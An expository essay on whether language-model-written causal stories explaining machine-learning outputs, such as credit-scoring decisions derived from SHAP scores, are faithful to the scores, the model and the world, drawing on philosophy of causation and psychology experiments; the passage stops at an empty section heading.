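# Causal-Narrative Explanations of Machine-Learning Outputs: Faithfulness and Verification

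## What a causal-narrative explanation is and what it claims

A causal-narrative explanation is a text that explains a machine-learning model's output as a connected sequence of causes and effects. For example, if a bank's model rates a loan applicant as a bad risk, the applicant might read that a low account balance raised the risk, that a long repayment period raised it further, and that the bank refused the loan as a result. Each claim in the text that one thing caused or changed another is a causal link. A language model (a system that produces text, such as GPT-4) writes the explanation, either for another model's prediction or for its own answer. Both kinds tend to be easy to read, but a language model can put "as a result" between any two clauses, so the phrase is not evidence that one event caused the other.

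An explanation that names a false cause can harm the person who reads it. A refused applicant may spend a year building up a balance that had no bearing on the refusal. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation when a decision that seriously affects them rests on the output of a high-risk AI system. Credit scoring is on the high-risk list (Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens, 2026, *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*). The Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation of July 2026, available on EUR-Lex, delays the rules that classify uses like credit scoring as high-risk until 2 December 2027. The regulation leaves Article 86 unchanged, so it is unclear whether a refused applicant can invoke the right before then. A bank's existing model may be exempt for longer, because the Act covers high-risk systems already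 in service on that date only once their design changes significantly.

### Predictions, features and scores

A credit model takes a row of facts about a person and returns a prediction, such as the probability that the loan will go bad. Each fact, such as the loan amount or the applicant's age, is called a feature. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (Cedro and Martens, 2026) gives an example from German Credit, a research dataset of 1,000 loan applications. The applicant is a 22-year-old woman who rents her home and wants 3,632 euros for a car. The model rates her a good credit risk.

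It is hard to see why by looking at the model. Cedro and Martens use random forests, which pool the votes of many decision trees, and they allow up to 250 trees per forest, each with its own branching series of tests. Researchers therefore turn to feature attribution, meaning a method that gives each input feature a score for its contribution to one prediction. A widely used method of this type is SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It splits a prediction into a sum:

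f(x) = φ₀ + φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φₙ

Here f(x) is the model's output for applicant x. The base value φ₀ is the model's average output, which is the best guess of an applicant's output when all the features are unknown. Each remaining φ is one feature's share of the gap between that average and the actual output. The shares must add up exactly to this gap, a property Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy.

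SHAP finds the shares by revealing the features one at a time and recording how far the expected output moves at each step. The size of a step depends on which features are already known. For example, an invented model has two features, loan amount and age, and an average output of 30% risk. For a young applicant with a large loan, the expected output is 40% when only the amount is known, 30% when only age is known, and 60% when both are known. If the amount comes first, it adds 10 points and age adds 20. If age comes first, it adds nothing and the amount adds 30. SHAP averages the two orders, which gives the amount 20 points and age 10. Added to the average of 30, these shares equal the model's output of 60.

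Neither order survives in the result. A model with 11 features, the number in Cedro and Martens's version of German Credit, has almost 40 million possible orders, and its SHAP scores are averages over all of them. (In practice, software takes shortcuts to avoid working through each one.)

### From the scores to a text

Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) introduced the usual method of turning such scores into prose in *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models* (XAI is short for explainable AI). They train a random forest and compute the SHAP scores for one of its predictions. They then give GPT-4 a prompt containing a description of the dataset and its features, an explanation of what SHAP scores mean, the predicted class, whether the prediction was correct, and a table of the applicant's feature values and scores. They instruct GPT-4 to write a "plausible, fluent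 story" of why the model could have made this prediction, in at most eight sentences, using the features with the largest scores and ending with a summary.

Later versions differ mostly in what else the prompt includes. Van den Bulck and colleagues include only the three largest scores, but add the applicant's full profile, the average values among accepted applicants, the predicted probability and the threshold for refusal. One of the resulting letters, to a different German Credit applicant, says the main obstacle is the length of the loan, and that 48 months is far above the average of about 18 among approved applicants. The letter reads as though this gap was the reason for the decision, but the average came from the prompt, and a SHAP score for loan length does not show that the credit model compared this applicant with approved ones.

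The language model never has access to the credit model. It works from a table and whatever it learned about loans and borrowers in training. Some prompts include explicit instructions to use that knowledge. Martens and colleagues built a system called XAIstories, and the prompt that Cedro and Martens reprint for it has the language model suggest why each feature contributed in the direction it did and bring in external knowledge. Martens and colleagues also describe a variant, LLMstories, whose prompt contains the features and the prediction but no scores, so the language model has no information about how the credit model reached its decision.

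### One applicant as a list and as a story

Cedro and Martens print five scores for the 22-year-old applicant and two texts to go with them. A plus sign pushes towards bad credit and a minus sign towards good. (Their caption describes a high-risk prediction, but both texts report a good rating, and so do the signs.)

| Feature and value | SHAP score | In the list | In the story |
|---|---|---|---|
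| Credit amount, 3,632 euros | +0.13 | Most important feature, +0.13 | The model "starts by looking at" the amount, which pushes towards bad credit |
| Age, 22 | −0.12 | Second most important, −0.12 | The "strongest counterweight", pulling back towards good credit |
| Housing, rents | −0.04 | Third, −0.04 | "Building on that shift", renting softens the initial concern |
| Purpose, car | −0.03 | Fourth, −0.03 | "In turn", a smaller effect in the same direction |
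| Sex, female | −0.03 | Fifth, −0.03 | Another small effect in the same direction |
| Sum of the five | −0.09 | No sum | "As a result", these factors outweigh the amount, and the rating is good |

Cedro and Martens call the list a description and the story a narrative. They argue that a list shows the reader only *what* influenced the prediction and leaves them to work out *why* from disjointed facts. That is a fair complaint, but both texts are based on the same five numbers, so anything in the story beyond those numbers came from its writer.

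The story's most obvious addition to the scores is a sequence of events, in which the model begins with the amount, becomes worried, and then shifts when it reaches the applicant's age. The scores contain no such order because SHAP averages over feature orderings. The sentences follow the size of the scores, largest first, which the XAIstories prompt also requires so that readers can tell how the features rank. The story presents this ranking as a series of events. A single decision tree does apply its tests in sequence, but different trees can test the features in different orders, and SHAP does not record any of them.

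The story also relates the features to one another. In it, renting softens a concern raised by the loan amount, as if housing had changed the amount's effect. Housing's score of −0.04 is its average share of the prediction, and that number alone doesn't show whether renting matters more, less or just as much when the loan is large.

The ending's arithmetic is correct for the scores shown, since the four favourable scores sum to −0.22, which more than cancels the +0.13. But the example leaves out the base value and six of the 11 features, so −0.09 is not the whole prediction. The base value or one of the missing features may have affected the rating more than anything in the story.

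Cedro and Martens take from the philosopher Wesley Salmon the condition that a story explains an outcome only if its events are causally relevant to that outcome. Their automatic measure of cause and effect cannot show whether a story meets this condition, because it starts from a count of phrases such as "therefore" and "as a result".

### Scores, model and world

According to the story, the applicant's age of 22 pulled the assessment towards good credit. A reader could understand this claim in three ways, each requiring a different check.

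The text may be a report of the scores. A text is *faithful to the scores* if it correctly reports the feature scores it came from. This one does, because the score for age is −0.12 and a negative score means good credit. Anyone with the table can check this, and language models sometimes get it wrong. Cedro and Martens print several more texts about what appears to be the same applicant, with the same score for age, and in one of them GPT-4.1, working from a different prompt, wrote that her young age had contributed to a *higher* risk rating.

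More often, a reader will take the sentence as a statement about the credit model. A text is *faithful to the model* if it names what produced the model's output. Checking the table again doesn't establish this, because the table itself might describe the model poorly. Lundberg and Lee acknowledge that computing SHAP values involves approximations. Some common methods, for instance, treat the features as independent, which age and housing probably are not. A more direct check is to change only the applicant's age and run the model again.

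A reader may also take the sentence as a fact about borrowers, namely that being 22 makes a person more likely to repay. A claim is *true of the world* if the factor it names causes the predicted outcome outside the model. One of the XAIstories texts shifts to this kind of claim without marking the change, suggesting that the rating may reflect "broader trends where responsible young renters can still be reliable borrowers". None of the scores is evidence for or against such a trend. The model's ability to predict who repays is also modest. Given one good and one bad risk from the test data, it ranks the pair correctly about two times in three.

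A text can pass one of these checks and fail the next. It may copy the scores perfectly when the scores misdescribe the model, or describe the model correctly when the model relies on something that has no effect on repayment, such as a coincidence in old records. Which check matters depends on the reader. An applicant who wants to contest a refusal needs to know which factors led to the model's output, even if they are poor grounds for refusal. A bank deciding whether to keep the model, or an applicant who wants to become a safer borrower, needs to know what actually affects repayment.

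### Faithfulness, plausibility and verification

The word "faithfulness" is ambiguous on its own because researchers in this field use it for different things. Van den Bulck and colleagues call a narrative faithful when it accurately translates the SHAP scores. Lundberg and Lee use the word for how well a simplified explanation fits the original model. A system could therefore get a perfect faithfulness result in the first sense without anyone having examined the model, so it helps to ask each time what the text is supposed to be faithful to.

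Plausibility is how convincing or sensible an explanation seems to a reader, whether or not it is faithful. Martens and colleagues ask for this in their prompt, which requests a "plausible" story. Readers can judge plausibility from the explanation alone, but they can't judge faithfulness to the model that way. A related notion, simulatability, is how well an observer who has read the explanation can predict the model's output on other inputs.

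Verifying a causal claim requires intervening on the model, which means setting a variable to a chosen value from outside to see what changes as a result. The claim is verified once someone has changed the supposed cause and observed the supposed effect. For example, Martens and colleagues blur one labelled segment of a photograph and run the classifier again. If the predicted class changes, they have a counterfactual explanation, a statement of how the output would have differed if some input had been different. They pass this to GPT-4, which writes a story about why the segment misled the classifier. The test verifies that blurring the segment changed the class, but it doesn't verify GPT-4's story about why.

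No test of that sort supports the credit story. SHAP compares the model's outputs with different features known and unknown, but the value it gives each feature is an average over many such comparisons. Cedro and Martens do not report changing this applicant's age and checking her new rating. The link "Age pulled the assessment towards good credit" may well be correct, but it is unverified.

### When a language model explains its own answer

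In the second family there is no separate credit model and usually no table of scores. Suppose a user asks a language model whether a loan looks safe, and it outputs "yes". When the user asks why, it generates the explanation that the applicant's steady income outweighed the size of the loan. This is a self-explanation, a language model's own account of why it gave an answer. A reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer, often as a series of steps joined by "so" and "therefore". Without scores, there is no question of faithfulness to them, but we can still ask whether the steady income produced the answer and whether it makes repayment more likely. The fact that the same network wrote both the answer and the reasons does not show that the reasons draw on whatever produced the answer. The model takes a reasoning trace as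 input when it writes the answer, so the trace can be among the causes of that answer, while an explanation written afterwards cannot. Finding out whether a particular step in the trace made a difference requires altering the step and checking whether the answer changes.

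## Theory: what makes a link, and a chain of links, causal

Altering a step to see whether the answer changes applies the interventionist account of causation, whose best-known versions come from the philosopher James Woodward and the computer scientist Judea Pearl. On their view, X causes Y if setting X to another value would change Y under stated conditions. A link such as "the low balance raised the risk" is therefore a claim about what would happen if someone changed the balance. It can be false even if the balance was low, the risk was high and the story puts them in the right order.

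### Setting a value and observing one

A falling barometer often comes before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm. This is a standard example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*. Low air pressure both lowers the needle and brings the storm. Moving the needle by hand overrides the pressure, so the reading no longer depends on the weather. Pearl writes do(X = x) for setting X to the value x from outside. If X is the reading and Y the storm, P(Y | X = x) is the probability of a storm when the needle happens to read x, and P(Y | do(X = x)) is the probability after someone has pushed it there. For a low reading, P(Y | X = x) is well above the usual chance of a storm, while P(Y | do(X = x)) equals the usual chance.

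Pearl describes a system with a set of equations, each giving one variable in terms of its direct causes. An intervention replaces the equation for one variable and leaves the other equations unchanged. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) illustrates this with a gas grill, where the gas level and the igniter determine the flame, and the flame determines how well the meat cooks. With the gas on high, the meat comes out well done. If an intervention sets the flame to low, the meat comes out rare but the gas stays on high, because the intervention affects only what depends on the flame.

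The size of a causal effect is the difference between two settings:

effect of changing X from x′ to x = Y[do(X = x), B] − Y[do(X = x′), B]

B stands for the circumstances, meaning the values of Y's other causes. They matter whenever causes interact. Suppose a credit model starts every applicant at a 10% risk and adds 20 percentage points only if the loan is large *and* the applicant is under 25. The effect of a large loan is then 20 points for a 22-year-old and zero for a 40-year-old, so "the large loan raised the risk" is true only of the younger applicant, even though the same model rated both.

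Woodward sets conditions on what counts as an intervention on X to test whether X causes Y. The intervention must be the only thing that determines X, and it must affect Y only through X. It must not share a cause with Y, or change Y's other causes except those through which X acts. A drug trial without a placebo breaks the second condition, because being given a pill can help patients even when the drug does nothing. For a credit model that reads a row of numbers, a researcher can meet the conditions by typing a new age into the row. The conditions are harder to meet with text. Deleting the sentence about income from a loan application also makes the application shorter, and a language model that responds to length might change its answer for that reason.

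Critics object that this account is circular because it defines causes in terms of interventions, and setting a variable is itself a way of causing something. The account is circular in this sense, so it cannot reduce causation to something non-causal. But testing whether X causes Y requires causal knowledge only about the intervention and Y's other causes. An experiment can therefore show whether X causes Y without assuming the answer.

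### Why order in time is not enough

Salmon's work explains why a story can be true and in the right order yet lack the causal relevance that Cedro and Martens ask for. In Salmon's *The First Decade (1948-57)*, all the apples in his refrigerator happen to be yellow. This does not explain any apple's colour, since a red apple would not turn yellow if he put it in. A story about a credit decision can make the same mistake with accurate facts. Even if the applicant rents and the model rated her a good risk, it may be false that the model rated her a good risk because she rents.

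Salmon wanted explanations to show the mechanisms behind an event. In Salmon (1990), *Scientific Explanation*, a process counts as causal if it can transmit a mark. For example, white light that passes through red glass stays red afterwards. A moving shadow can't transmit a mark, because altering it at one point leaves no trace further on, even though its positions follow one another in order. The steps of a story can also follow one another in order without one causing the next.

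Interventionism and a simple theory of physical processes differ on whether an absence can be a cause. If a gardener fails to water a plant and it dies, the interventionist counts the failure as a cause, because watering would have changed the outcome. Under the process theory, the failure is not a cause, because nothing passed from the gardener to the plant. The interventionist view is more useful for explaining a model, since explanations of refused applications often cite something missing, such as a guarantor or a long employment record. A researcher can test such an explanation by adding a guarantor to the application and running the model again.

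### Two true links and a false chain

Suppose a small network computes a hidden value h from an input x, and then an output y from both:

h = x
y = h − x

When x = 1, h = 1 and y = 0. Changing x to 2 changes h to 2, so x causes h. Setting h to 2 while holding x at 1 changes y to 1, so h causes y. But x does not cause y, even though both links are causal. If x changes to 2 and the network runs as usual, h also changes to 2 and y is 2 − 2 = 0, and y stays at 0 whatever the value of x.

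The input x affects the output y both directly and through h, and the two effects cancel. In the terms of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, x is a direct cause of y, because changing x with h held fixed changes y, but it is not a total cause, because changing x without fixing h leaves y unchanged. A narrative that follows only the route through h accurately describes part of the mechanism, but an applicant who changes x after reading it will not change the output.

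Hitchcock (2001), in *The Intransitivity of Causation Revealed in Equations and Graphs*, discusses a case of this kind outside machine learning. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The boulder caused the ducking and the ducking saved the hiker's life, yet few people would say that the boulder saved the hiker, because it created the danger as well as the warning.

A chain of causal links can also fail to be causal as a whole when it has only one route. In another of Hitchcock's examples, a dog bites a right-handed terrorist on the right hand, so he presses the detonator with his left, and the bomb explodes. The bite changed how he pressed the detonator, and pressing it set off the bomb, but without the bite he would have pressed it with his right hand. Credit models with risk bands can have the same structure. Suppose a missed payment moves an applicant from the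 medium band to the high band, and the bank accepts only the low band. Each link in the explanation "The missed payment put you in the high-risk band, and we refused the loan as a result" would pass a test. Without the missed payment, though, the applicant would have been in the medium band and the bank would still have refused.

Some philosophers dispute this conclusion. David Lewis held that whenever each event in a chain causes the next, the first causes the last. L. A. Paul argued that the dog-bite case is no real exception, since the bite caused the push to be left-handed while the explosion depended only on there being a push. Paul's diagnosis helps in reading narratives because it locates the trouble in a middle term that means one thing in the first clause and another in the second. Whoever is right about the word "cause", removing the missed payment would not have changed the decision.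 In many chains the first event does cause the last, and *Sufficient Conditions for Causality to Be Transitive* (2022) gives natural conditions that guarantee this.

### When removing a cause changes nothing

A bank refuses a loan if the applicant has a low balance or a short employment record, and this applicant has both. Changing only the balance or only the employment record would not change the decision, because the other is enough for a refusal. Under a test that changes one feature at a time, neither feature would count as a cause, so the refusal would have none.

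Lee, Plecko and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Explanations through Counterfactual Variable Attributions*, illustrate the point with grass wetted by both rain and a sprinkler. To handle such cases, they intervene on sets of variables as well as single ones. In the loan example, fixing both the balance and the short employment record gets the applicant the loan, which shows that the pair matters. Hitchcock's main definition of a cause also misses such cases, but he offers a weaker version that lets a researcher remove one condition before testing the other. Once the short employment record is no longer a problem, the balance does make a difference.

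Averaged scores lose this structure. Compare the bank above with a stricter-sounding rule, under which it refuses only applicants who have *both* problems. Measure each feature's contribution against an applicant with neither problem, averaging over the two orders as SHAP does:

| | Bank refuses if either problem is present | Bank refuses only if both are present |
|---|---|---|
| Share for low balance | ½ | ½ |
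| Share for short employment record | ½ | ½ |
| Applicant fixes the balance only | Still refused | Accepted |

The scores are identical, but an applicant needs the opposite advice. A narrative written from these scores could say that the balance and the employment record "together led to" the refusal, and a reader would probably conclude that fixing one would help.

A backup cause can hide the role of the actual cause. Some organisms have a backup gene that stays inactive while the main gene works and takes over if it fails. Disabling the main gene then leaves the trait unchanged, even though the main gene was producing it. Geneticists reveal the main gene's role by keeping the backup inactive while they vary the main gene. So a single test in which the outcome stays the same is weak evidence that a factor played no part, though it is good evidence that changing the factor alone would not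 have changed the outcome.

### How doubt accumulates

So far each link has been either true or false. In practice, someone who checks a narrative will usually be more or less confident in each link. If there are five links, each with a 90% chance of being true, and the chances are independent, the probability that all five are true is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 0.59

The links in a chain of five fairly good ones are thus only a little more likely than not to all be true. To be 90% sure that all five are true, a checker would need to be about 98% sure of each.

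The links in one narrative are rarely independent. A language model that has misread the table may get several links wrong at once. If errors cluster this way and accuracy per link stays the same, more narratives contain no errors. Without independence, the probability that all five 90% links are true can lie anywhere from 50% to 90%. It can't exceed 90% because a chain is never more likely to be true than its least likely link. Adding a step never raises the probability, though readers tend to put more confidence in a detailed story. Even the 59% covers only the separate links, so the risk-band story would count as a success although its conclusion is false.

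### A shared cause, and the order of importance

Suppose half of a bank's applicants are under 25, and all of those applicants rent while the rest own their homes. The bank's model ignores housing and rates only applicants under 25 as high risk. In the records, every renter therefore has a high rating and no homeowner does. A writer who sees those records might explain that renting suggested an unsettled life, which raised the risk. But age accounts for both the renting and the rating, so if a researcher changes every applicant's housing status to "rents" and leaves their ages alone, the same half still get a high rating.

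A reasoning trace can mislead in the same way. A language model reads a loan application, writes "the applicant has a steady income", and then answers "yes". The application may have caused both the sentence and the answer, without the sentence influencing the answer. The two would still occur together across many applications.

Gat, Calderon and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful Explanations of Black-Box NLP Models Using LLM-Generated Counterfactuals*, turned this problem into a formal criterion. They study models that classify text, and they ask how much a concept in the text, such as the food or the service in a restaurant review, affects the model's output f. For a change of the concept T from t to t′, the average effect is

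CaCE = E[f(x) | do(T = t′)] − E[f(x) | do(T = t)]

where E is the average over the texts x that would result. (CaCE stands for causal concept effect.) An explanation method is *order-faithful* if, on average, it ranks one change above another exactly when the causal effect of that change really is larger. The method may get every size wrong as long as the order is right. Gat and colleagues regard this as a minimum, since a method that puts gender below experience in a hiring model, when gender has the larger effect, has misdescribed the model.

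They then prove that methods which work only from observed data can't guarantee even the order. An invented example shows how the proof works. A model gives a review 1 point for praising the food and 2 points for praising the service. In the reviews on file, diners always praise both or neither. There are two ways this could have come about:

- In one town, good food puts diners in a generous mood, so they praise the service too. Improving the food adds 3 points, and changing only the view of the service adds 2. Food has the larger effect.
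- In another town, a hidden factor, the owner's budget, determines both. Improving the food alone adds 1 point, and improving the service alone adds 2. Service has the larger effect.

The reviews and the model's scores are the same in both towns, so a method that uses only these must produce the same ranking in both, and that ranking will be wrong in one of them. The general proof likewise adds a hidden common cause that reverses the true order for some model without changing the observed texts.

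By contrast, Gat and colleagues prove that a method based on approximate counterfactuals is always order-faithful. Such a method compares the model's output on a text with its output on a version in which the concept has changed. They have a language model write the new version, with instructions to hold some other concepts fixed. The proof assumes that the new versions give, on average, the same outputs as a true intervention. It also assumes a causal graph, a diagram of which concepts influence which. Someone changing the food in a review from the first town has to let the praise for service change too, but has to keep it fixed in a review from the second. With the wrong graph, the ranking can be wrong again.

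The theorem alone doesn't show that SHAP's rankings are wrong, because SHAP runs the model on altered inputs and so is not a pure function of past records. Order-faithfulness is a property of averages over many texts, so a method could have it and still give a false account of why one applicant was refused. A correct ranking of causes also doesn't supply the links between them.

### What readers add to a causal account

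An account can get the causes right and still give readers a false idea of how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, distinguish causal attribution, which explains behaviour by a chain of causes, from social attribution, which explains it by intentions or beliefs, as in "she drank the water because she was thirsty". People also make social attributions about models. A user who notices that a translation system always makes doctors male may conclude that it "believes" doctors are men, although it contains no explicit system of beliefs.

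Jacovi and Goldberg's main example is a text classifier with two parts. A selector picks out some words, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had generally accepted the selected words as a faithful explanation, because nothing else reaches the predictor. In the example, an invented review calls a film an interesting history of Iran but is disappointed that it's so short. The selector has learned to associate the word "Iran" with negative reviews. It therefore predicts "negative" and passes on only the word "disappointed", from which the predictor also predicts "negative". A reader who sees "disappointed" highlighted assumes that the classifier found the important word and then classified the review by it, but changing "Iran" to "Hawaii" would have made the prediction positive.

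The final link is true here, since the predictor did respond to "disappointed", but the reader wrongly assumes that the selection is a summary made before any decision. Jacovi and Goldberg call an explanation method *human-aligned* if the model behaves the way people will infer from the explanation. To test whether hidden signals of this general sort occur in practice, they also trained a separate network to guess a classifier's decision from only the positions of the highlighted words. On a collection of news articles where chance would give 25%, the guesses were right 35% to 42% of the time for three existing systems. On some other datasets the margin over chance was tiny, in one case about a tenth of a percentage point. The result shows that the positions often carried information about the decision, but it doesn't prove that the predictors used it.

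Jacovi and Goldberg argue against trying to solve this by asking for more plausible explanations, because the person asking wants to understand the decision, not to be persuaded of it. In their example, "disappointed" is a far more plausible reason for a negative rating than "Iran", but it is the wrong one. They propose instead to change the process so that it matches a claim readers can safely make. The classifier first decides from the full text, the selector then picks out words, and a final check confirms that those words alone produce the same decision. The reader can take the words as supporting evidence, though not as everything that mattered.

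The German Credit story also encourages social attribution, because describing the model as having an "initial concern" that later softens makes it sound like a loan officer thinking through a case.

### Verifying a whole chain

Suppose a story explains that a missed payment put the applicant in the high-risk band and that the bank refused the loan as a result. To check the links, a researcher removes the missed payment and sees whether the band changes, then sets the band to another value and sees whether the decision changes. The second test requires access to the middle of the process, which researchers get in a neural network by patching activations, or overwriting internal values during a run. Some stories contain nothing that anyone could overwrite. A researcher can't lower the "initial concern" in the German Credit model and see what happens until someone specifies which quantity it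 refers to. Until then, the link is untested because it isn't a definite claim.

The chain as a whole needs its own test. The researcher removes the missed payment, lets the band and everything else change as they normally would, and looks at the final decision. If the decision changes, the researcher can check whether the band was responsible by removing the missed payment again while holding the band at "high". If the decision still changes, the missed payment must affect it by some route that the story leaves out.

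Both tests presuppose a contrast. "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a good answer to why he drank water rather than nothing, but a poor one to why he drank water rather than tea. Jacovi and Goldberg, who give this example, follow earlier writers in calling the unrealised alternative the *foil*. "Why was the loan refused?" could likewise mean refused rather than approved, or rather than approved for a smaller sum. The choice of foil can even make something count as a cause. Hitchcock points out that if we take seriously the possibility of the dog mauling the terrorist too badly for him to press anything, the fact that it merely bit him does help to explain the explosion. If a narrative doesn't state its contrast, a checker has to guess which value to change the supposed cause to.

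Finally, a result for one value doesn't establish a claim about a range. Suppose a letter says that a loan term above 36 months leads to refusal, but the only test compared 48 months with 18. The bank's threshold might be at 24 or 40. There may also be no single threshold, and the model might refuse at 48 months but accept at 60. The claim should also be tested on other applicants, because causes can interact. Even if each of the 11 features in German Credit had only two values, there would be 2,048 possible applicants, so a researcher will normally have to test a sample and state the range in which the claim held.

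Researchers can test a claim about the model in these ways because they can run the model as often as necessary. A claim about the world, such as that a low balance makes people default, is harder to test because nobody can reset a borrower's balance and replay the loan. Lee and colleagues note that observational data almost never determine a full causal model, so such claims usually rest on assumptions about how the data arose.

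### Selection and falsehood

Every explanation leaves things out, so it may seem unreasonable to hold an eight-sentence letter to this standard. Salmon discusses Peter Railton's notion of an *ideal explanatory text*, a complete account of everything that bears on an event. Nobody tries to write one. People pick out the portions that interest them, choosing what to include and in how much detail on practical grounds. Lee and colleagues, who follow Lewis in treating an explanation as information about an event's causal history, give the example of a forest fire. Oxygen was a cause, but it is always present, so a helpful account mentions the lightning. Hitchcock's *Three Concepts of Causation* similarly distinguishes the causal structure of a system from the everyday practice of attributing an outcome to particular causes.

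The reply is correct, but it only justifies leaving causes out, not including non-causes. Lee and colleagues require that an explanation give no credit to a variable that could not have affected the outcome in any situation consistent with what was observed. An empty explanation would meet this requirement, so they also require the explanation to reveal causes wherever an admissible method could. The renting story fails the first requirement however short it is, because housing had no effect on the model.

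An omission becomes a falsehood when the missing part would reverse what the text leads readers to expect from a change. Leaving oxygen out of an explanation of the fire is harmless, because nobody will plan on oxygen being absent. But if a refusal letter cites a low balance and omits an employment record that was sufficient for refusal by itself, an applicant who raises the balance will be turned down again. The same letter could be adequate for a bank employee who only wants to know which rules the application broke. To make it adequate for the applicant, the bank would have to add one sentence: "Raising your balance alone would not have changed our decision."

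## Psychological experiments on why people prefer causal stories

Researchers who turn feature scores into stories often argue from psychology that people think in causal stories, so a story is the natural form for an explanation. Experiments since the 1970s solidly support the premise that people think this way, but they mostly measured what people believed, remembered and liked, and seldom whether the preferred story was true.

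### Jurors and the order of the evidence

Jurors in a criminal trial hear about events out of sequence and with gaps, because each witness describes only what he or she knows. Pennington and Hastie (1987), in *Explanation-Based Decision Making*, proposed that jurors use general knowledge to fill the gaps, build a causal story of what happened, and then choose the verdict that fits it best. In this "story model", jurors' confidence depends on how complete, consistent and plausible the story is, and on whether a rival story fits as well.

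Their earlier studies had found that jurors who chose different verdicts had different stories in mind. That left open the possibility that jurors pick a verdict first and make up a story afterwards to justify it. To find out whether the story influences the verdict, Pennington and Hastie varied how easy each side's story was to build. They played 130 students a 100-sentence summary of a real murder trial, half of it prosecution evidence and half defence evidence. Each side's sentences came either in the order in which the events had happened (story order) or in the order in which witnesses had described them at the trial (witness order). The students then chose between murder and not guilty. The table gives the percentage who chose guilty:

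| | Defence in story order | Defence in witness order |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecution in story order | 59% | 78% |
| Prosecution in witness order | 31% | 63% |

All four groups heard the same sentences, but the share of guilty verdicts ranged from 31% to 78% depending on which side's evidence was presented in story order. This is good evidence that making a story easier to construct changes what people believe, although it comes from a single case with about 32 students per group.

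More worryingly, students who heard both sides in story order were more confident than the rest, whichever verdict they chose, a result Pennington and Hastie had not predicted. But that group split 59% to 41% on the verdict, so at least 41% of the most confident group was wrong, whichever verdict was right.

*What's the story?* (Hastie, 2008) describes a later study in which 20 students thought aloud while deciding whether a company should pay punitive damages. Fifteen relied mainly on a chronological story, and only one fully considered every legal element in the judge's instructions. The students inferred many of the causal links themselves, and corporate greed was a common one because all the defendants were corporations.

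Twelve of the same students also reasoned more carefully, considering whether the company's conduct had caused the harm, although the instructions did not mention causation. Seven of them clearly did so by imagining the case without that conduct, for example by asking whether an assault in a shopping mall would still have happened with more guards on duty. This is the interventionist question, though the students could answer it only by imagining the outcome.

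Hastie cites a finding that jurors convict more often when the defence tells a weak story than when it tells none.

### Memory for events on a causal chain

The psychologists Tom Trabasso and Paul van den Broek studied which parts of a story people remember. They drew each story as a network, linking two events if the later one would not have happened without the earlier one in the circumstances of the story. If a girl loses her bus fare, passes a red door as she walks home in the rain, and catches a cold, the lost fare is on the causal chain that leads to the cold, but the red door is not. They found that people recalled events on the chain from opening to outcome better than events off it. People also recalled events with more causal connections better and judged them more important. *Causal coherence improves episodic memory of dynamic events* extends the finding from texts to events that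 people watch.

A refused applicant may act on a letter months after reading it, so what they remember matters. But the links in these networks hold only within the story, and readers of fiction remember chains of events that never took place. If a credit letter links renting to a lower risk, that link should make the claim easier to remember, whether or not housing affected the model's output.

### The preference for fewer causes

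Lombrozo (2007), in *Simplicity and probability in causal explanation*, tested whether people judge explanations with fewer causes to be better and more likely to be true. In one scenario, an alien has two symptoms. One disease could explain both symptoms, or two other diseases could explain one each. Participants tended to find the single disease the more satisfying explanation.

Guessing a single disease is often sensible, because having two rare diseases at once is usually less likely than having one. Vrantsidis and Lombrozo (2022) discuss the possibility that people use simplicity as a clue to probabilities they don't know. But Lombrozo's participants favored the single disease more than the probabilities justified, preferring it until the pair was about four times as likely. For instance, suppose the single disease affects one alien in 100, and the other two each affect one in five,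 independently of each other. One alien in 25 then has both, which is four times as many as have the single disease.

A causal story can be long and still count as simple. According to *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations*, simplicity depends on how many unexplained causes a story has, a definition it takes partly from *Ockham's Razor Cuts to the Root*. For example, a story in which a lost job led to a low balance, which raised the risk, which led to a refusal has three links but only one unexplained cause, the lost job. A writer can therefore add links without losing the appeal of simplicity.

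People don't always prefer simpler explanations. *Causal Structure and Probability Information Modulate the Preference for Simple Explanations* tested 544 adults and found that the preference for simplicity was strongest when they chose between one cause and two to explain two independent effects. It was modest when the two causes jointly explained a single effect, and it reversed under a third causal structure. In *Simplicity and Complexity Preferences in Causal Explanation*, Johnson, Valenti and Keil found a strong preference for simplicity in physical systems but not in social ones. When Jeffrey Zemla and colleagues asked everyday questions, such as why China's population was rising despite its one-child policy, people preferred answers that gave several causes. They also seemed to assume that the causes were true even when they weren't.

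People sometimes prefer an explanation for reasons that have nothing to do with whether it is true. In six of the 13 experiments in Dai (2025), *How People Understand Causal and Counterfactual Explanations*, people chose between competing causes, such as diseases that might explain a patient's symptoms. They preferred diseases that doctors can treat to those with no known treatment, although having a treatment doesn't make a diagnosis more likely. Simplicity mattered more to them than treatability. By analogy, a refused applicant might more readily believe a letter that blames their account balance than one that blames their age, because they can change their balance.

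### Miller's argument

In 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller published a long survey of decades of research in philosophy and psychology on how people explain things to one another. He argued that AI researchers had been designing explanations to suit themselves and should follow this research instead. It had found that people usually ask why one thing happened *rather than another*, and that they expect a few selected causes, not all of them. People also find causes more satisfying than probabilities, and they fit an explanation to what the listener already believes. Miller reasoned that users will probably expect the same of a machine, so designers should meet those expectations. Cedro and Martens present their case for narrative as a continuation of this argument.

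This is reasonable advice about presentation. A letter that answers "why refused rather than approved?" with two or three causes will help an applicant more than a table of 11 scores. But the survey describes how people explain, and their explanations can be wrong. Miller acknowledged that the most likely explanation is not always the best one for a person. That is harmless if the designer selects from causes that have already passed a test. But if a language model chooses causes because they make a good story, the psychological findings are no evidence that those causes are true.

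### How the same habits mislead

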